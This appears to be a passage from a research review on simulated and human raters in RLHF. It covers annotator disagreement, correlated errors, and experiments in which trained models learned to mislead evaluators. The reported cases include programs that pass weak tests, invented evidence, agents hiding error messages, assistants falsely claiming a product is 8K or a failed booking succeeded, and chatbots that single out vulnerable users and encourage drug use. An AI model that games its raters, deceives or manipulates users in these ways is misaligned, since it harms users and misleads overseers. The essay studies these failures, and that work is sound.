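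The model also disagrees with people most often on texts where people disagree among themselves, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found. This is reassuring if the aim is to recover the majority verdict, because many of the model's apparent errors are on texts with no clear answer. But it is not evidence that the model can predict how people would split on those texts.

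Most of the evidence suggests that prompted language models reproduce disagreement among human annotators poorly. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, concludes that language models' judgments show less disagreement than human judgments do. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) finds that models capture the labels for emotions in text but not the uncertainty about them. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites work in which models' answers only partly matched the pattern of human disagreement, and did so differently for each model. Little of this work is about summaries or translations, where disagreement may be easier or harder to predict.

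A language model's probabilities don't necessarily show how much human raters would disagree. When PaLM 2 gives one summary 0.6, that is the probability of its next word, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the judgments of 60% of readers. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't help much either. The *Hy-MT3* team had ten trained annotators score 651 translations on a 100-point scale and ran its own LLM annotator ten times on each. The standard deviation was 15.6 points among the people and 3.3 among the runs, and the team counts the smaller spread as an advantage in stability. However, this compares ten people with one program run ten times. A fair comparison would use one person scoring the same translation ten times, since some of the 15.6 points may be real differences of opinion.

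A pool of simulated annotators that run on different models produces more variation, but that variation may not match human disagreement. In *AlpacaFarm*, most of the disagreement between simulated annotators came from differences between GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003, and preferences were reversed equally often for clear and doubtful pairs. The pool's amount of disagreement was fairly close to that of humans, but the paper didn't check whether the simulated annotators disagreed about the same texts as the humans did.

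Simulating one person's view is harder still. Researchers often try this by describing the person in the prompt, a technique that *Beyond Consensus* calls methodologically limited. A description such as "a retired teacher" is little help in predicting whether that reader wants dates in a summary. A better test would give the model some of a person's past choices and compare its predictions for new pairs with the answers the person gives when asked twice. An agreement rate calculated over a crowd can't replace this test, because a majority verdict misrepresents readers with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalised summaries.

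## Which failures can a simulated rater hide?

A simulated rater makes only the errors its designers gave it, so an experiment that uses one can't reveal the effects of any others. Designers usually add random errors. The errors they leave out are mostly ones that many people share, such as trusting a confident tone.

### Random and systematic error

Adding raters cancels out random errors but reinforces an error the raters share. Suppose nine people compare two summaries, and each independently picks the better one 75% of the time. The majority is then right about 95% of the time. If the worse summary contains an impressive false claim, so that each person picks the better one only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time. With 99 people, it is right about 2% of the time.

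Nearly all the noise rules described earlier produce random errors, because the output with the higher hidden score wins at least half the time. The length-dependent flips that Cho, Kim and Kim tested are an exception.

A shared error is also hard to notice in the data. In the example above, a reward model that always preferred the false summary would agree with 60% of the individual labels, while a correct model would agree with only 40%. Anyone who tested both models on new labels from the same raters would choose the wrong one.

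Errors can be partly shared too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions in which people annotate may shift what they reward and make their answers correlated. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ, then n raters provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, nine raters are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under five.

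The damage also depends on which pairs people get wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on Anthropic HH after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the learned signal intact, while reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. This was a harsh test because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas a logistic rater gets at least half of its near ties right.

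### Errors that raters can't check

A rater who can't read the source can't tell that the earlier false translation, "the senate did not confirm the judge", says the opposite of the original, and may well prefer it to a clumsy but correct version. Someone who rates a summary without time to open the documents has the same problem with an invented date.

BLEU also scored the false sentence higher, but only because more of its words matched the reference. Unlike training on BLEU, training on this rater's preferences rewards a system for sounding convincing.

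An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a summariser is unsure of a date. Leaving it out earns 0. Including it earns 1 if the rater notices nothing wrong and −1 if the rater catches an error. If the summariser's guesses are right only 20% of the time, and the rater catches 30% of the wrong ones, a guess earns on average

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1) = 0.52

A rater who caught every error would give an average rating of −0.6. Training on real ratings would therefore teach the summariser to guess, while training on scores from a simulated rater with access to all the dates would teach it to leave the date out. Collecting more human ratings wouldn't help, because missed errors always push the average up.

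*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses raters who see only part of what happened. In its deliberately simple examples, an agent carries out tasks on a computer and the rater reads only a log file. If the agent can hide error messages, a failed task may look like a success, and training can reward the agent for hiding them. The paper calls this deceptive inflation. A rater who distrusts short logs causes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent fills the log with detail that the rater would rather not read. A summariser could likewise learn to pad its summaries with quotations to reassure a suspicious reader.

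### Persuading raters without improving

The best-known experiment on this problem is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on two tasks where they could establish the right answer, then asked people to judge the outputs within a time limit. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question. In the second, the model wrote a short program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it.

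The question-answering models learned from one of two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows the change in how often people judged an output correct, and the share of wrong outputs they accepted.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
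| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The question-answering models had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programs had become harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Evaluators spent about as much time on the new outputs as on the old ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

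However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, describes serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut each story to about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original set-up, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

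They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall, so the original result depended on more than the shortened stories.

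In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend withholding the story from the simulated rater as a way to simulate people who have no time to read long documents. But their human evaluators had the story and three minutes to search it. Because the simulated rater had less information than the people it stood for, training probably rewarded persuasion more than human feedback would have.

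The programming result is better evidence because checking a program doesn't require a story. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not re-run that experiment.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an assistant that advises shoppers. After the assistant was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements all became more common.

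### Beliefs about the system

People may also judge an output by what they think the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants compared pairs of videos of a self-driving car. Each pair had a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had seen neither.

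People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small: in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes would have the stronger preference for caution about 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either. The analysis covers 46 people per group and includes only the answers they gave with extreme confidence, so it provides little evidence about hesitant raters.

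Such preferences can be reasonable. A fast route along a cliff is good for a perfect driver but terrible for one who sometimes swerves. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this with an agent that crosses a grid containing cliffs and takes a random step with probability ε. A simulated labeller compared routes assuming that this probability was ε′, which could differ from ε.

When the agent never took random steps, labellers who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, and those who expected random steps half the time produced 3.47. When the agent did take random steps half the time, labellers who knew this produced −7.36, and those who assumed perfect control produced −8.45. When it took random steps 10% of the time, however, labellers who assumed perfect control produced a better result (3.11) than those who knew the true rate (1.47).

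Nobody has shown the same effect for summaries in these experiments, but a reader who has caught a summariser inventing facts may start to prefer vague summaries to detailed ones, even when the details are right. ROUGE cannot reflect that change in preference, because it gives a summary the same score whatever the system did before.

### Answers without a stable preference

Every simulated rater with a hidden score has a preference about every pair. Real people sometimes answer without one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should establish whether answers measure preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

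- **Non-attitudes**, which people give because the form requires an answer.
- **Constructed preferences**, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment.
- **Measurement artefacts**, which come from a confusing task or careless reading.
- **Genuine preferences**, which stay fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

Ghafouri and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated identical text at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

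In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The inconsistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, whereas random noise would leave the average roughly unchanged. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. This doesn't show that the remaining raters were right, since someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. Ratings near the top of a scale also have little room to vary, which could produce part of the association between inconsistency and lower ratings.

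A simulated rater could represent non-attitudes by answering some questions at random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models are possible but object that such models treat different problems alike. An answer with no preference behind it is worth discarding, but one that depends on the question's wording still contains some information about what the person values. Random answers also don't fix the evaluation, because the experimenter still grades the system against a hidden score for those questions, although the real person has no preference for the system to match.

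People can also lose track of which answer they chose. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants didn't report the switch in 91% of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. A rater's explanation is therefore weak evidence that the original choice reflected a settled preference. The 91% figure is not an error rate for ordinary labels, because ordinary annotation contains no such switches.

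Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. Choosing between a readable summary and a garbled one is likely an example. People are less likely to have a settled view about which of two good summaries has the better emphasis.

### What does a label stand for?

Even two people with stable preferences can disagree without either being wrong. Whether a simulator should treat their disagreement as error depends on what the label is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators may have: extending the designers' judgment to new cases, providing evidence about a fact or about public opinion, or exercising authority on behalf of a population. The table applies these roles to summaries.

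| The label stands for | Example question | Whose judgment counts | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| the designers' intent | Does this fit our house style? | the designers' | mostly error |
| evidence of a fact | Does the article support this claim? | people able to check | mostly error |
| evidence of public opinion | Would readers find this wording offensive? | a representative sample | part of the answer |
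| a population's say | Should summaries of this political dispute take a side? | a representative group with the right to decide | a conflict for a fair procedure to settle |

Researchers rarely state which role they have in mind, but their methods often imply one. Coyne classifies OpenAI's InstructGPT project as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and selected labellers partly for agreeing with them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold reward model came from that project, so its scores are best read as an estimate of what OpenAI's researchers wanted, and a falling score as a move away from what they wanted.

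Metrics are harder to classify. ROUGE at best reflects the choices of the very few people who wrote the references, and it is poor evidence that a summary is factually accurate.

Coyne discusses Constitutional AI, in which a prompted language model judges outputs by written principles. The principles extend the designers' intent, but the model draws on its training text to apply them, and that text may reflect moral reasoning, community standards or both. If a simulated label from such a system differs from readers' judgements, the label alone doesn't show whether the designers wrote a bad principle or the model misjudged what readers think.

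The role also determines the right test. High agreement between raters is a good sign when they are estimating a fact or the designers' wishes, but it is a poor requirement when the label should represent a population whose members disagree. A simulated rater that always gives the majority's answer would easily meet that requirement, and a system trained on that rater could get a perfect final score while failing every reader in the minority.

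No level of agreement would give a simulated rater authority in Coyne's sense. A representative group has authority partly because of who its members are and how they were chosen, and a program that predicts their votes lacks both. The program could still apply principles that such a group had written, as in a variation called Collective Constitutional AI. The authority would then come from the group's decision, which the program would only extend to new cases.

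### Simulators with a known bias

These objections apply to some simulators more than others. A researcher can build a bias or a blind spot into a simulated rater, keep a separate record of the truth, and measure how far the rater's judgements diverge from it during training. This is very hard with real raters, because someone first has to find out what they missed.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used this design for a shopping assistant. The assistant could see each product's features, but the simulated shopper, played by a language model with 70 billion parameters, had to rely on what the assistant said. After choosing a product or deciding not to buy, the shopper judged the service. The researchers calculated the true benefit U separately:

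- U = 0 if the shopper bought nothing.
- U = −1 if the product did not meet the shopper's requirement.
- U = the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if it did.

A shopper who pays $500 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $400 gets a U of 0.8. As training progressed, satisfaction rose while average U fell below zero, so the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant falsely told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the products were 8K.

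Liang and colleagues then let the simulated shopper see a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the service. True benefit rose during training and became positive. The outcome did not depend on the assistant's claims, so exaggerating no longer improved its rating. In an online study with real people, the assistant trained this way also improved participants' outcomes and satisfaction. The human study matters because the size of the original problem depended on how readily a language model playing a shopper believed the assistant.

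In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated users who rewarded harmful behaviour. Some rated a chatbot highly when it encouraged them to do things like take drugs. Others could not see that a booking had failed, and the chatbot learned to tell them that it had succeeded.

In the therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour even when only 2% of users rewarded it. It used clues in the conversation to recognise those users and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. Such a small group would hardly change the average rating. Using language models to filter out bad conversations helped in some cases, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

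The researchers generated the vulnerable users with instructions that described them as gullible or overdependent, which made these users easier to identify than real people might be. Williams and colleagues say that their simulated feedback isn't representative of users in general, but is plausible for a minority. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist and leave recognisable clues, but not how many of them there are.

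In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues studied the blind spot before simulating it. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers built a simulated rater that approved any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people, while the full set of tests correlated at only 0.49. The biased simulator was therefore a better model of the evaluators than a correct one would have been, and the programs it rewarded later misled real people.

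### When nobody knows the bias

If researchers know how raters err, they can try to correct for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists documented human biases, including a tendency to agree and a preference for views like one's own. It describes correcting them by "inverting" a model of human behaviour, which means working backwards from the biased answer to the judgment the person would have given without the bias. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's answers are likely to match their true preferences. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods.

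Both corrections need information beyond the ratings themselves. Suppose people rate one summary 0.4 points higher than another that is 100 words shorter. The extra words may be worth 0.4 points to them, or the words may be worthless and people may overrate length by 0.4 points per 100 words. The ratings are the same in both cases, and collecting more of them would only make the estimate of the 0.4-point difference more precise.

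A length correction removes something readers want if longer summaries really are better, but leaving it out trains the system to pad if they aren't. A researcher could simulate both cases and calculate exactly how much the correction helps or harms in each. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies modelling the flaws in human feedback as a separate difficulty from collecting good feedback. Simulations can show how much harm a wrong model would do, but finding out which model is wrong requires evidence about real readers.
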